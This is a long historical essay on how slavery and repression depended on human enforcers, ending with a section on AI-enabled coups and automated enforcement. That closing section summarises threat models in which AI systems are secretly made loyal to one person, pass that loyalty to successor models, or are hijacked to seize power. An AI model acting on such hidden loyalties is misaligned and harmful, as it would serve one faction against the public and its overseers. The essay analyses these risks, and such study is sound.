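The government's ability to repress also depended partly on Black people. In the mid-1980s about 40 per cent of South Africa's 45,000 police were Black, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Black Police Caught in Web of S. African Strife*. By mid-1991 the force was much larger, with about 109,000 people including civilian staff, of whom 49,000 were Black and 47,000 were white (Rauch, 1991, *Deconstructing the South African Police*). The army had Black soldiers too, although Grundy's *The use of Blacks in the South African armed forces* describes an unwritten doctrine that Black people should not be armed.

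Protesters attacked Black police and burned their homes to make them quit. About 144 police died in such attacks between 1984 and 1987, most of them Black officers who lived in the townships, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Few resigned. Some thought the protesters were criminals, and anyone who left would have had trouble finding another job.

From 1986 the government recruited thousands more Black men as special constables and municipal police. At first, some constables received as little as six weeks' training. The TRC estimates that there were about 22,000 special constables and municipal police by the end of the decade. Their pay and conditions were poor, and some went on strike or deserted. In December 1987 about 60 municipal policemen mutinied against their white commander in Sebokeng, south of Johannesburg. Riot police defeated them in a gun battle, wounding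 seven, and arrested 19.

If most Black police had refused to serve at the same time, the government would have had to send many more white conscripts into the townships, which would have further damaged the economy and the government's popularity with white voters. But it could easily replace a few dozen mutineers. Most of the special constables had been unemployed when they joined, and the shortage of jobs that made strikers replaceable also gave the police a steady supply of recruits.

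## Arming the enslaved in wartime

South Africa's government could hire Black constables for a wage, but rulers who wanted slaves to fight usually had to offer them freedom, which meant giving up some of the labour they were fighting to keep. They also had to give weapons to people whom the free population had tried to keep unarmed. Sparta took this risk with its helots, and many later rulers did the same. *Arming Slaves* (Christopher Brown and Philip Morgan, 2006), a comparative volume that begins with classical Greece, presents the practice as neither uncommon nor paradoxical.

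In the muster example, 300 militiamen can hold off 900 rebels. Suppose they train 100 slaves to fight as well as militiamen do. If the new soldiers stay loyal, the force of 400 can hold off 1,200 rebels. If they join a revolt, they cancel out 100 militiamen, and the remaining 200 can hold off only 600 other rebels. If revolt is the only threat, arming these men makes sense only if they are more likely to stay loyal than to rebel. A foreign army on the coast could justify arming them at worse odds.

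When a government armed an enslaved man, it gained a soldier, but his owner lost a strong young worker and had to live near armed Black men. Owners therefore often opposed the policy even when it was meant to protect them.

### Freedom for a few, or for the enemy's slaves

South Carolina's legislators tried to limit what they offered slaves for fighting. In 1703, fearing a French or Spanish invasion, they let owners arm "trusty slaves" if one came. Under the terms Butler quotes, a slave who killed or captured an enemy would go free if a white person could confirm it, and the colony would compensate his owner. The colony would also free and support any slave disabled in the fighting. The French and Spanish attacked Charleston in 1706, but Butler knows of no surviving record that the colony freed anyone for fighting them. In 1720, during another war with Spain, the legislators offered only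 £10 for each enemy.

Lord Dunmore, the last royal governor of Virginia, made a broader offer in November 1775, after rebels had driven him onto a ship. He promised freedom to rebels' slaves and indentured servants who could bear arms and would join him, but he did not free his own slaves. Somewhere between 800 and 2,000 people reached him, and he formed the men into what he called the Ethiopian Regiment. Smallpox killed hundreds of his followers, and only about 300 left Virginia with him the next summer. His offer also gave undecided planters a strong reason to join the rebels.

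Other British commanders made similar offers later in the war. In 1783 British ships took about 3,000 Black refugees from New York to Nova Scotia. But the planters of Virginia and South Carolina had won, and slavery there soon grew again.

In the Spanish American wars of independence, both sides recruited slaves. From 1813 the government in Buenos Aires made owners sell it some of their male slaves, who would be free after five years in the army. Perhaps 2,000 of them crossed the Andes with José de San Martín in 1817 to drive the Spanish from Chile. By one often-repeated count, fewer than 150 came home. Some had deserted or settled elsewhere, but many had died.

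Simón Bolívar, who led the war further north, learned the value of such recruits from his enemies. In 1814 a royalist army that included many slaves and poor horsemen destroyed his Venezuelan republic. Two years later, Haiti's president gave him ships and guns in return for a promise to free the slaves. Bolívar then offered freedom to men who enlisted and to their families, but said that those who refused would stay enslaved. In 1820 he asked for several thousand more slaves as soldiers, arguing partly that the war would reduce what he saw as a dangerously large slave population. Slavery survived in Venezuela until 1854.

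### The West India Regiments

Britain armed slaves to protect slavery. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and began recruiting the people it had freed, while fever was killing British soldiers in the Caribbean. General John Vaughan told the British government that a thousand Black soldiers under British officers would be more useful than three thousand Europeans. He cited the sepoys in India as a precedent. In 1795 the government created the West India Regiments as a permanent part of the British Army.

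Colonists bitterly opposed the plan. *Race, Military Spectacle and the West India Regiments* explains that few owners would sell their strongest and most reliable slaves at the price the army offered, and few free Black men would enlist. The army therefore bought most of its recruits from slave traders. Buckley, in *The British Army's African Recruitment Policy, 1790-1807*, estimates that it bought 13,400 men by 1808 for about £925,000, or £69 each. One contractor agreed to supply 2,500 recruits in four months. They had to be aged 18 to 30 and at least five feet tall, and the army would reject any man "incumbered with a Family or Follower".

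Buckley argues that these purchases were an important reason why Parliament did not abolish the slave trade until 1807. William Pitt, the prime minister, spoke against the trade, but his government was one of its largest customers. The purchases are well documented, but Buckley's account of Pitt's motives is less certain because it rests partly on the assumption that Pitt must have known about and approved them. Opposition in the House of Lords and fear of another revolution like Haiti's also delayed abolition.

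The soldiers received pay, rations and uniforms like those of white troops, but for years lawyers disagreed about whether they were still slaves. The soldiers had good reason to worry about their status. Tobago had raised a separate unit of slave soldiers, the Black Rangers, in 1795. According to Gott's *Rebellions, Revolts and Mutinies in the Caribbean*, the authorities disbanded it in 1800 under pressure from planters and sold the men back into slavery. Two former Rangers then helped to plan a revolt for Christmas 1801. More than 1,000 slaves were involved, and the militia had barely 200 men, but the authorities heard rumours and arrested the leaders.

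In April 1802 soldiers of the 8th West India Regiment mutinied on Dominica. The governor, Andrew Cochrane Johnstone, who also supplied slaves to the army, had been making the soldiers clear his land, and officers had stolen their pay. Britain and France were making peace, and the men heard that the army would disband them and return them to slavery, as had happened in Tobago. They killed several officers before other troops defeated them. Between 60 and 100 mutineers died.

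Most of the regiments stayed loyal, however. When new recruits in Jamaica mutinied in 1808, older Black soldiers helped defeat them, and in 1816 men of the 1st West India Regiment helped put down a slave revolt in Barbados. Parliament had freed all serving slave soldiers in 1807, and some later received pensions, according to the National Army Museum's *The West India Regiments*.

### The Union army

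At the start of the American Civil War, the Union army turned Black volunteers away. President Lincoln feared that arming them would drive the slave states still in the Union, such as Kentucky, to secede. But the army needed men, and slaves kept escaping to its camps. In July 1862 Congress allowed Lincoln to enlist Black men and promised freedom to recruits whose owners were rebels. Large-scale recruiting began in 1863.

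About 179,000 Black men served in the Union army, roughly a tenth of its soldiers, and nearly 20,000 more served in the navy. *LAS professor rejects myth that blacks fought for rebels in large numbers* (Peterson, 2013) quotes the historian Bruce Levine as saying that the Union recruited about 80 per cent of these men in slave states. A man who escaped from a plantation and enlisted deprived the Confederacy of his labour as well as strengthening the Union army.

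The Union kept its promise of freedom but did not treat Black soldiers equally. At first, a Black private received $10 a month, minus $3 for clothing, while a white private received $13 plus his clothing. Some Black regiments refused any pay until Congress equalized it in 1864. Confederate troops killed many Black soldiers who tried to surrender. About one in five Black soldiers died during the war, mostly of disease. In May 1866, white mobs in Memphis killed 46 Black people after clashes between the police and recently discharged Black soldiers.

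### The Confederate debate

In January 1864 the Confederate general Patrick Cleburne proposed that the South arm its slaves. Thirteen other officers signed his paper. He argued that the Union could recruit its own people, Europeans and southern slaves, while the South could recruit only its white men. He also argued that slavery had become a military weakness, because slaves told Union troops where Confederate forces were, and owners near the front, hoping to save their property, stopped supporting the Confederacy.

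Cleburne wanted to train a large reserve of slaves and to free, within a reasonable time, every slave who stayed loyal to the South. He wrote that armed slaves would be "a thousand fold more dangerous" than unarmed ones, so the South had to make them free beyond doubt. Another general thought his paper bordered on treason and sent it to Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, who ordered it suppressed.

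By the following winter the South had only about a quarter as many men in the field as the Union, and Confederates again considered arming slaves. Howell Cobb, a Georgia politician and general, attacked the idea in a letter to the secretary of war in January 1865. "If slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong," he wrote, but he insisted that they would not. The theory held that Black people were fit only to obey white masters. Black regiments had already fought well in several major battles, so by Cobb's test the theory was wrong.

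Cobb's practical objections were stronger. He thought white soldiers would leave if slaves joined the army, and that nobody could trust Black troops on their own. William Porcher Miles, a Confederate congressman, gave up his earlier support for the plan because he feared that armed slaves would go over to the Union. Cobb seems to have feared Black soldiers more than emancipation, since he would rather have abolished slavery in return for British and French help than armed the slaves.

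Robert E. Lee, the South's leading general, answered such objections by arguing that the Union would arm the slaves if the South did not. In a letter to Andrew Hunter, a Virginia legislator, he recommended freeing recruits immediately, freeing their families after the war and adopting a plan for general emancipation. He thought slaves would not fight for the promise of later freedom when they could have it at once by joining the enemy.

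A simple calculation supports Lee and suggests that by then even his offer was too late. Suppose that one soldier in five dies on either side, that a Union victory frees every slave, and that a man who joins the Union army stays free whoever wins. The Confederacy promises freedom after the war, and he thinks there is an even chance that it will keep its word. His chances of ending the war alive and free are then:

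| Chance of Union victory | Stay on the plantation | Fight for the Confederacy | Fight for the Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (perhaps early 1864) | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% (perhaps early 1865) | 90% | 76% | 80% |

On these invented numbers, the Confederacy might in early 1864 have recruited enslaved men who could not reach Union lines. A year later, those men would have done better to stay at home, because fighting for the Confederacy would have given them only an 80 per cent chance of freedom even if they fully trusted its promise.

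The Confederate Congress offered less than Lee wanted. The law of 13 March 1865, reproduced in the Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Confederate Law Authorizing the Enlistment of Black Soldiers*, let Davis ask owners for slaves but freed nobody without the consent of the owner and the state. If too few owners agreed, he could ask the states for up to a quarter of their male slaves aged 18 to 45. Davis's War Department then ruled that it would take only slaves who agreed to serve and whose owners had freed them in writing. By Levine's count, the army raised about 60 men, and they saw almost no fighting before Richmond fell on 3 April.

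In *Review of Bruce Levine's Confederate Emancipation*, Cook (2006) describes Levine's argument that supporters of the Confederate plan to arm and free enslaved people meant to keep them as dependent labourers on white-owned land. Cook thinks the evidence may not be quite enough to prove this. But Cleburne, one of the plan's supporters, expected that necessity and "a wise legislation" would force freed people to work.

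### The Mamluks

Muslim rulers found a way to make slave soldiers reliable for long periods. From the ninth century they bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppes beyond their borders, and trained them as cavalry. The Arabic word *mamluk* means "owned", although a master usually freed his mamluks when they finished training.

They were loyal partly because they were isolated. As a review of *Arming Slaves* explains, they had no relatives in the country and no part in its political and religious quarrels. Years together in barracks also bound them to one another and to the master who had raised them. They were well paid, and the best became commanders, so they had much more to lose than field slaves did. The British army preferred recruits without families for similar reasons, but it never let Black soldiers become officers.

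Saladin's dynasty in Egypt relied on mamluks from the 1170s. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought far more than his predecessors had, and stationed his best regiment, the Bahriyya, on an island in the Nile. He died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading. The Bahriyya helped defeat the crusaders, but al-Salih's son Turanshah gave important posts to his own followers. In May 1250 officers of the Bahriyya killed him, and mamluk commanders took power. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

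The slave soldiers had been loyal to the man who bought and promoted them, and his son could not inherit that loyalty. This was a known danger, since Turkish slave soldiers had murdered a caliph in Iraq in 861. Mamluk sultans later had the same problem, as senior commanders often pushed aside a dead sultan's young son.

### Whether arming slaves undermined slavery

The coup of 1250 destroyed a dynasty but did not weaken slavery, because the Mamluk rulers kept buying boys for their armies. Slave soldiers could endanger their masters without wanting to free other slaves.

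| Slaves armed | Approximate number | Slavery there about 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, from 1703 | Very few | Much larger |
| Dunmore's regiment, 1775–76 | Several hundred | Larger in Virginia |
| West India Regiments, from 1795 | 13,400 | Still legal, but Britain had banned the slave trade |
| Union army, 1862–65 | 179,000, including free men | Abolished |

The review of *Arming Slaves* finds no correlation in American history between slave revolts and the arming of slaves. Soldiers had a place in the existing order that they could lose by rebelling. The main exception is Saint-Domingue, where three governments were competing to recruit Black soldiers. The mutiny in Dominica and the plot in Tobago followed broken promises or the fear of them, so arming slaves seems to have been most dangerous when rulers tried to take back what they had offered.

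Competition between rulers did most to improve the terms offered to slave soldiers. Without a rival, a ruler could choose a few trusted men and free only those. When an enemy also offered freedom, the ruler had to match the offer or risk losing the men, and every new promise made it harder to keep their families enslaved. But a generous offer freed few people if the ruler who made it lost, as Dunmore did. Peace also ended the competition, which helps explain why the soldiers in Dominica were so afraid in 1802.

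Kentucky comes closest to showing the effect of enlistment alone. The state stayed in the Union, so Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation did not apply there, and its government defended slavery throughout the war. From 1864 the Union army freed Kentucky slaves who enlisted, even without their owners' consent. About 24,000 Black Kentuckians served, more than half of the state's Black men of military age. In March 1865 Congress also freed the soldiers' wives and children. When the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery that December, probably only a minority of the state's 225,000 slaves were still in bondage.

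## What ended slavery in the Americas

Enlistment did much to end slavery in Kentucky, but in most of the Americas few slaves became soldiers. Slavery was legal almost everywhere from Canada to Argentina in 1790 and had been outlawed throughout the Americas by 1890.

| Place | Slavery ended | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue (Haiti) | 1793 | French officials needed rebel slaves as soldiers |
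| Chile | 1823 | A law of the new republic, after its war of independence |
| Mexico | 1829 to 1837 | Decrees and laws of the new republic |
| British colonies | 1834 to 1838 | An Act of Parliament, after a large revolt and a petition campaign |
| French colonies | 1848 | A revolution in Paris |
| Danish West Indies | 1848 | Slaves rose on St Croix and the governor gave way |
| Peru | 1854 | Both sides in a civil war wanted recruits |
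| Dutch Caribbean colonies | 1863 | A Dutch law that compensated owners |
| United States | 1865 | The Union won the Civil War |
| Cuba | 1886 | Spanish laws, after a long war in which both sides freed slaves who fought |
| Brazil | 1888 | A law, after mass flight from the plantations |

Historians usually explain these abolitions by revolt, war, economic decline or political campaigning. Several of the cases involve more than one of these.

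### Whether revolts deserve the credit

C. L. R. James, a historian from Trinidad, made the classic case that revolt ended slavery in *The Black Jacobins* (1938). He argued that the slaves of Saint-Domingue freed themselves, and that the French legislators who abolished slavery in 1794 were accepting what the slaves had already won. After that, every slave-owning government knew that a revolt could succeed. Publishers Weekly's review of James Walvin's *Freedom* quotes his similar view that slaves were "the critical element in securing their own freedom".

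The French historian Nelly Schmidt writes that a slave revolt preceded and hastened every emancipation decree in the French, British, Spanish, Danish and Dutch colonies. The Portuguese historian João Pedro Marques disputes this in "Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery", the central essay in *Who Abolished Slavery?* (2010), a debate edited by Seymour Drescher and Pieter Emmer. He points out that slaves had also rebelled in the ancient and medieval worlds without bringing about abolition. He doubts that everyone who rebelled, ran away or killed themselves was trying to end slavery as an institution. He also argues that most emancipation laws did not follow a revolt, unless revolts several decades earlier count.

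The Dutch case supports him, since the last large slave revolt in a Dutch Caribbean colony, on Curaçao in 1795, came 68 years before abolition. The Danish case is closer to Schmidt's account. In July 1848 thousands of slaves gathered at the fort in Frederiksted, on St Croix, and the governor declared them free. But Denmark had already scheduled abolition for 1859, so the rising brought freedom forward by 11 years.

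Marques is right that revolts do not explain abolition in general. But his test, whether revolts were a necessary or sufficient cause, is too strict to settle how much they mattered in a particular case. Revolts had failed to end slavery for two thousand years, but from the 1780s some people in Europe wanted abolition and could use the news of a revolt. Britain is the best place to look for such an effect.

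### The Jamaican rising and the Act of 1833

British abolitionists began to organize in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. From 1823 the abolitionists campaigned for better treatment of slaves, and from 1830 for full emancipation.

Two large revolts took place during these campaigns. In August 1823 thousands of slaves rose in Demerara, now part of Guyana, because they believed planters were hiding rights the British government had granted them. They killed very few white people. Høgsbjerg's *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823* calls the uprising "collective bargaining by slave revolt". The authorities blamed John Smith, an English missionary, who died in prison under sentence of death. His treatment caused outrage in Britain.

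The Jamaican rising of 1831–32 began as a plan for a strike. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, persuaded slaves in the north-west to refuse to work after Christmas unless their owners paid them. On 27 December a fire on the Kensington estate, above Montego Bay, was the signal for the revolt, which spread across four parishes. Estimates of the number of rebels range from 20,000 to 60,000. They burned buildings and machinery worth over £1 million, but only about 14 white people died. Soldiers, militiamen and the courts killed more than 500 slaves.

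The army defeated the main revolt within a few weeks. White colonists then wrecked the chapels of missionaries they blamed for it, and some of the missionaries sailed home to campaign against slavery. Parliament set up committees on slavery in May 1832. In June the Reform Act abolished many small constituencies, some of which had elected MPs friendly to the planters. After an election that winter, about 1.3 million people signed petitions against slavery. The Slavery Abolition Act became law in August 1833, 20 months after the fire at Kensington.

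This timing makes it plausible that the revolt helped, but does not show how much it contributed compared with the Reform Act and the petitions. Officials did worry about another rising. Henry Taylor, who worked on the policy at the Colonial Office, thought slaves who expected freedom would not wait much longer for it.

The Act was generous to owners. Britain paid them £20 million, about 5 per cent of its national income, and required former slaves to keep working for them as apprentices. Field workers owed 40½ unpaid hours a week until 1840. Scanlan notes in *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* that 29 of the 31 members of Parliament who owned Caribbean plantations supported the Act.

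Many apprentices did not believe that apprenticeship was the freedom they had heard about. In August 1834 hundreds of them gathered in a churchyard in British Guiana and refused to work without wages. The governor brought soldiers, the crowd went home, and a court hanged Damon, one of the leaders. Apprenticeship ended early, in 1838, but the authorities could still enforce labour when they wanted to.

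### Economic decline or campaigning

Eric Williams, a Trinidadian historian who later became the country's prime minister, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery when it no longer needed it. Soil in the older islands was wearing out and planters were deep in debt. They could sell their sugar in Britain only because high duties kept out cheaper sugar from Cuba and Brazil. Manufacturers wanted cheap food for their workers and access to foreign markets, so they had no reason to defend the planters. Williams thought this explained why, in 1833, Parliament accepted moral arguments it had resisted for decades.

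Drescher has spent much of his career arguing that Britain gave up a slave system that was still profitable and could have grown. In *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade*, he looks at Trinidad and Demerara, which Britain had taken from Spain and the Netherlands. In 1802 Trinidad had almost as much unused land fit for sugar as Jamaica, but only about 10,000 slaves, compared with Jamaica's quarter of a million. Abolitionists feared that planters would bring in a million more Africans to farm Trinidad's unused land.

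Parliament limited the supply of slaves to Britain's Caribbean colonies by banning the Atlantic slave trade and restricting the movement of slaves between colonies. From 1808 to 1833 Trinidad and Demerara together received fewer than 1,000 slaves a year. Cuba imported about 17 times as many, and Brazil more than 40 times as many. Between 1817 and 1830 the slave population of the British Caribbean fell by about 8 per cent, while Cuba's rose by 55 per cent.

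Compensation payments also support Drescher's argument, since officials based them on slave prices in the 1820s. Owners in Demerara received nearly three times as much for each field worker as owners in St Kitts, an older sugar island. Slavery was therefore most valuable in the colonies where British law had most restricted its growth.

Drescher's argument is stronger, because slave-grown sugar was not failing in the Caribbean as a whole, and the law itself caused much of the British colonies' relative decline. But Williams may be partly right about the older islands, where owners had more reason to take the government's money.

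If slavery was still profitable, someone had to persuade Parliament to abolish it. Drescher credits a mass movement, which organized boycotts of slave-grown sugar, sent thousands of petitions and asked candidates to promise to vote for abolition. This campaign explains better than economic decline why taxpayers agreed to buy out the planters. But by 1833 the movement had been campaigning against slavery or the slave trade for over 40 years, so the campaign does not fully explain why abolition passed that year.

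### Revolts and votes in Parliament

In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, Leon-Ablan (2024) tries to measure how revolts affected Parliament. Nobody opposed the abolition bill at its second reading, so there is no list of who supported it. He instead uses seven divisive votes from June and July 1833 on details such as compensation and apprenticeship. He counts a borough as abolitionist if at least one of its members took the abolitionists' side in any of them. By this measure, 89 of the 192 boroughs he studied in England and Wales were abolitionist.

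Compensation records list who owned slaves and in which colony. Leon-Ablan counts the residents of each borough who owned slaves in a colony that had a large revolt between 1823 and 1832. He then compares boroughs within the same county, adjusting for the total number of slave owners, earlier petitions and changes in sugar exports, among other things. A borough with twice as many affected owners was about 9 percentage points more likely to vote with the abolitionists (0.137 × ln 2). Across all the boroughs, he attributes 37 to 43 votes to the revolts, over two-fifths of the abolitionist total.

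He found a similar pattern when he compared owners within Jamaica, using only the four parishes where the rising of 1831–32 took place. Owners in Barbados, which had no large revolt in these years, made no clear difference to the vote. The effect of owners in St Vincent was also unclear, but only because the estimate was less precise. The estimated effect was slightly larger than Jamaica's, so that comparison is weak.

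Leon-Ablan thinks the revolts worked by reducing the value of slaves, much as the risk of escape did in Maryland. Suppose a slave earns an absentee owner £5 a year. At 10 per cent interest, the slave is worth £50 to the owner, so he refuses £30 in compensation. If a revolt convinces him that he has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing everything, the value falls to £25 (£5 ÷ (0.10 + 0.10)). He then asks his member of Parliament to support abolition with compensation.

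| Yearly chance of losing everything | Value of the slave to the owner | Would he accept £30? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £50 | No |
| 5% | £33 | No |
| 10% | £25 | Yes |
| 15% | £20 | Yes |

Some evidence supports this. Jamaican slave prices fell after unrest on the island in the winter of 1823–24, and boroughs with many owners affected by a revolt sent more petitions for abolition afterwards. These boroughs were no more likely than others to elect candidates who had promised to support abolition, so they do not seem to have been more hostile to slavery already. But the price records stop in 1827, four years before the largest revolt.

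A more serious problem is that four of the seven votes were attempts to reduce, refuse or hold back the owners' compensation. An owner who wanted to exchange his slaves for government money had reason to oppose these attempts. The link between revolts and votes may therefore be real even if Leon-Ablan's explanation is wrong. For example, residents of towns where many people owned slaves in Jamaica may have heard more about the rising and its brutal suppression. Leon-Ablan considers such an explanation unlikely, because most residents would not have known where their neighbours owned slaves.

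The study also cannot show that the Act would have failed without the revolts. Ministers had proposed abolition before any of the seven votes took place. The study detects only differences between boroughs, so it would miss it if the Jamaican rising frightened the cabinet or turned the whole country against the planters.

Leon-Ablan's figures also support the argument that campaigning helped. About 60 per cent of the members who had promised to support abolition sided with the abolitionists at least once, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Many of those who promised were probably abolitionists already, but the campaign helped voters identify them.

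### War and the general strike in the United States

War explains the timing of abolition in the United States much better than economic decline or campaigning does, since slavery there was secure in 1860 and gone by the end of 1865. Neither decline nor campaigning can explain abolition there, because slaves had never been worth more than in 1860 and abolitionists could not campaign openly in the South.

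W. E. B. Du Bois argued in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) that slaves decided the American Civil War through a general strike. As Union armies advanced, people left the plantations and went to work for the Union. He estimated that about half a million eventually did so, roughly one in seven of the Confederacy's slaves. Others stayed but worked less. The South relied on slaves to grow its food, build its fortifications and repair its railways, so each person who left weakened its army.

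The slaves who stayed on Confederate plantations also kept some white men out of the army. In October 1862 the Confederate Congress excused one white man from the draft on each plantation with at least 20 slaves. Owners wanted someone there to keep order, but the law angered poorer soldiers, who complained that they were fighting for rich men's property.

One objection is that Union armies made the flight possible. Half a million people over four years would average about 125,000 a year, more than 150 times the 803 escapes recorded in 1860. A greater desire for freedom could hardly explain an increase that large. In Texas, by contrast, the Union army occupied little territory during the war. Owners elsewhere moved tens of thousands of slaves there to keep them out of reach, and most remained in bondage until Union troops arrived in June 1865.

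The objection is right that the Union army made it possible for enslaved people to leave, but the army did not set out to free them. Abraham Lincoln had promised in March 1861 not to interfere with slavery where it existed, and some Union officers returned runaways that year. In May, three enslaved men whom the Confederates had put to work on a gun battery escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. General Benjamin Butler refused to send them back because that would help the enemy. Hundreds more soon followed them to the fort.

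Congress had to decide what to do with the slaves who fled to Union army camps. In August 1861 it let the army keep those who had worked for Confederate forces, and in March 1862 it forbade officers to return any runaways. This reversed much of the Fugitive Slave Act in practice. If few slaves had come to the camps, the Union might well have tried for longer to win the war without interfering with slavery.

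"General strike" is a loose description of these events, because most people left alone or in small groups, and most slaves in the Confederacy did not reach Union lines. But the Union gained workers, guides and soldiers because slaves chose to come, which the term captures and accounts of the armies leave out.

### Mass flight in Brazil

Brazil had no civil war in the 1880s, so it comes closer to showing what a withdrawal of labour could do in peacetime. An 1871 law had freed children born to slave mothers from then on, although owners could use their labour until they were 21. By 1887 the number of registered slaves had fallen to about 720,000, less than half the number in the early 1870s.

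Other people had already begun refusing to cooperate with the owners. In 1881 boatmen in Fortaleza, in the north-eastern province of Ceará, refused to carry slaves out to ships that would take them south for sale. Ceará abolished slavery in 1884. In São Paulo, Brazil's main area of coffee expansion, the lawyer Antônio Bento led a network that sent agents onto plantations to encourage slaves to leave. Railway workers helped to hide them, and thousands of fugitives settled near the port of Santos, where local people protected them. In 1886 parliament banned the whipping of slaves as a legal punishment, which removed one of the state's main deterrents to escape.

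In October 1887 a group of slaves left estates near Capivari, in São Paulo province, and walked through the town of Itu towards Santos, fighting off police who tried to stop them. *Combates impressos, fugas de escravos e abolicionismo (Rio de Janeiro, 1887)* (Silva 2025) examines how newspapers described the march. Writers who supported the owners called it an insurrection, a crime for which the leaders could be executed, and demanded troops. The abolitionist politician Joaquim Nabuco called it an exodus and said that the fugitives were unarmed. Silva warns historians against taking the word "insurrection" at face value, since it helped to justify repression. Nabuco's language had a political purpose too. He claimed, without having done a survey, that only one or two of the first ten people one met in the street would want the fugitives caught.

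Later that month, members of the Military Club, an officers' association, petitioned Princess Isabel, who was ruling while her father was abroad. They accepted that the army should put down a revolt that threatened public order, but asked her not to send soldiers to capture "poor Black people who flee from slavery".

Sympathy for the slaves may not have been the officers' only motive. *Soldados da política* (Ribeiro, 2023) shows that some officers were already quarrelling with the government in 1886, partly because of party politics. The Liberals had lost power the year before. The war minister punished Colonel Cunha Matos, who had Liberal connections, for answering a Conservative politician in the press. A Liberal senator, who was also a general, called the punishment an insult to the whole army. An officer could have signed the petition because he disliked slavery, the government or having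 to catch runaway slaves.

Owners could no longer count on the army, and the police could not stop so many people. Many planters in São Paulo freed their slaves on condition that they stay for a few more harvests. They were also recruiting Italian immigrants, which made slaves easier to replace and abolition easier to accept. Planters in the older coffee districts near Rio de Janeiro, who attracted few immigrants, held out longer. Only nine deputies voted against the law that ended slavery at once, without compensation, and Isabel signed it on 13 May 1888.

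### Whether enforcement broke first

In these four cases, slaves withdrew their labor on a large scale and the enforcement coalition lost important members, though the order of these two events varied.

| Case | Enforcement weakened | Slaves withdrew their work | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue | 1789 to 1791, as free people fought one another | From August 1791, by revolt | Enforcement weakened |
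| British Caribbean | 1833, when Parliament stopped supporting slavery | 1831–32, by strike and revolt | Slaves withdrew |
| American South | 1861, when war divided the country | 1861 to 1865, mostly by flight | Enforcement weakened |
| Brazil | From 1881, as boatmen and others refused to help | 1886 to 1888, mostly by flight | Enforcement weakened |

Enforcement weakened first in three of the four cases. This fits the earlier argument that a quarrel among the free makes each slave more willing to take the risk. In Brazil, weaker enforcement and flight then reinforced each other. Each successful escape encouraged others, and as the number of fugitives grew, soldiers and police found catching them more unpleasant.

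Weaker enforcement did not produce abolition by itself. The French commissioners in Saint-Domingue had promised to preserve slavery, Lincoln had promised to leave it alone, and many Brazilian planters hoped to keep it for another decade. They gave way after so many slaves had left or taken up arms that restoring the old order looked very difficult or impossible. Quarrels among the free gave slaves an opportunity, and how slaves used it largely decided whether slavery ended.

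The British case differs because the Jamaican strikers acted while the troops were still loyal, and lost within weeks. They won more from Parliament than they could have won from the planters. Parliament was part of the coalition that enforced slavery, since it supplied troops and warships. When it voted for abolition, some Jamaican planters talked of leaving the empire, but they could not have controlled the island without British forces. Planters in the American South could call on millions of white neighbours, so they were able to leave the Union and fight for four years.

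## What changes when the enforcers are machines

In Brazil, soldiers who did not want to hunt runaways helped to end slavery. Arendt wrote that every government has needed people to carry out its violence, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could free a ruler from this dependence, because they might let "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he liked. She cited the engineer M. W. Thring, who predicted in the late 1960s that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". Thring was wrong about the date, but robots now fight in Ukraine.

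A ruler with robot soldiers would still lack what Arendt called power, because nobody would be acting with him. She thought violence could destroy power but never create it. But she accepted that a gun could produce instant and "perfect obedience", and obedience was most of what slave owners wanted.

### How a ruler could stop needing people

The modern form of the argument covers officials and workers as well as soldiers. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and can control robots as capable as human soldiers. Today, even dictators rely on many people, some of whom may refuse an unlawful order. AI systems could do the same jobs while being loyal to one person.

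A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him personally. The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to him and have each generation of AI build the same loyalty into the next. A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else might take over the army's existing robots. None of them would need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

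*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody seized power. States have needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, which has given governments a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's income, the government could tax AI profits instead. The paper compares this with states funded by oil, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

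### Which dependences machines could remove

Automated enforcers are machines that watch, police or fight with few or no human operators who could refuse orders. Their main effect would be to make masters less dependent on one another. With enough armed robots, Plato's slave owner could live safely in the wilderness. He would also have less reason to share with poorer neighbours, because he would no longer need them to ride patrol.

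Some of what patrols did is already easy to automate. Unlike a southern patroller, a camera can watch a road all night. AI software can search the video for a face, but police still have to make the arrests.

Software that reads messages could detect some of what informers used to report, without anyone betraying a friend. If it had even a 5 per cent chance of catching each plotter, it would almost certainly expose a plot of 100 people. Plotters could still meet in person, away from any phone, and then only an informer or a hidden microphone would expose them.

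Such software would also flag innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million are plotting, and the software flags 99 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a hundred would be guilty. A ruler who needs the suspects' work has a reason to find out which of them are guilty, but a ruler who doesn't need it could imprison them all.

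Rulers who ran short of soldiers often had to bargain with the ruled, as Sparta did when it freed helots who fought. As of late 2026, the war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how far machines can replace soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. Most of their work is still transport. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* cites a defence ministry count of more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in 2026.

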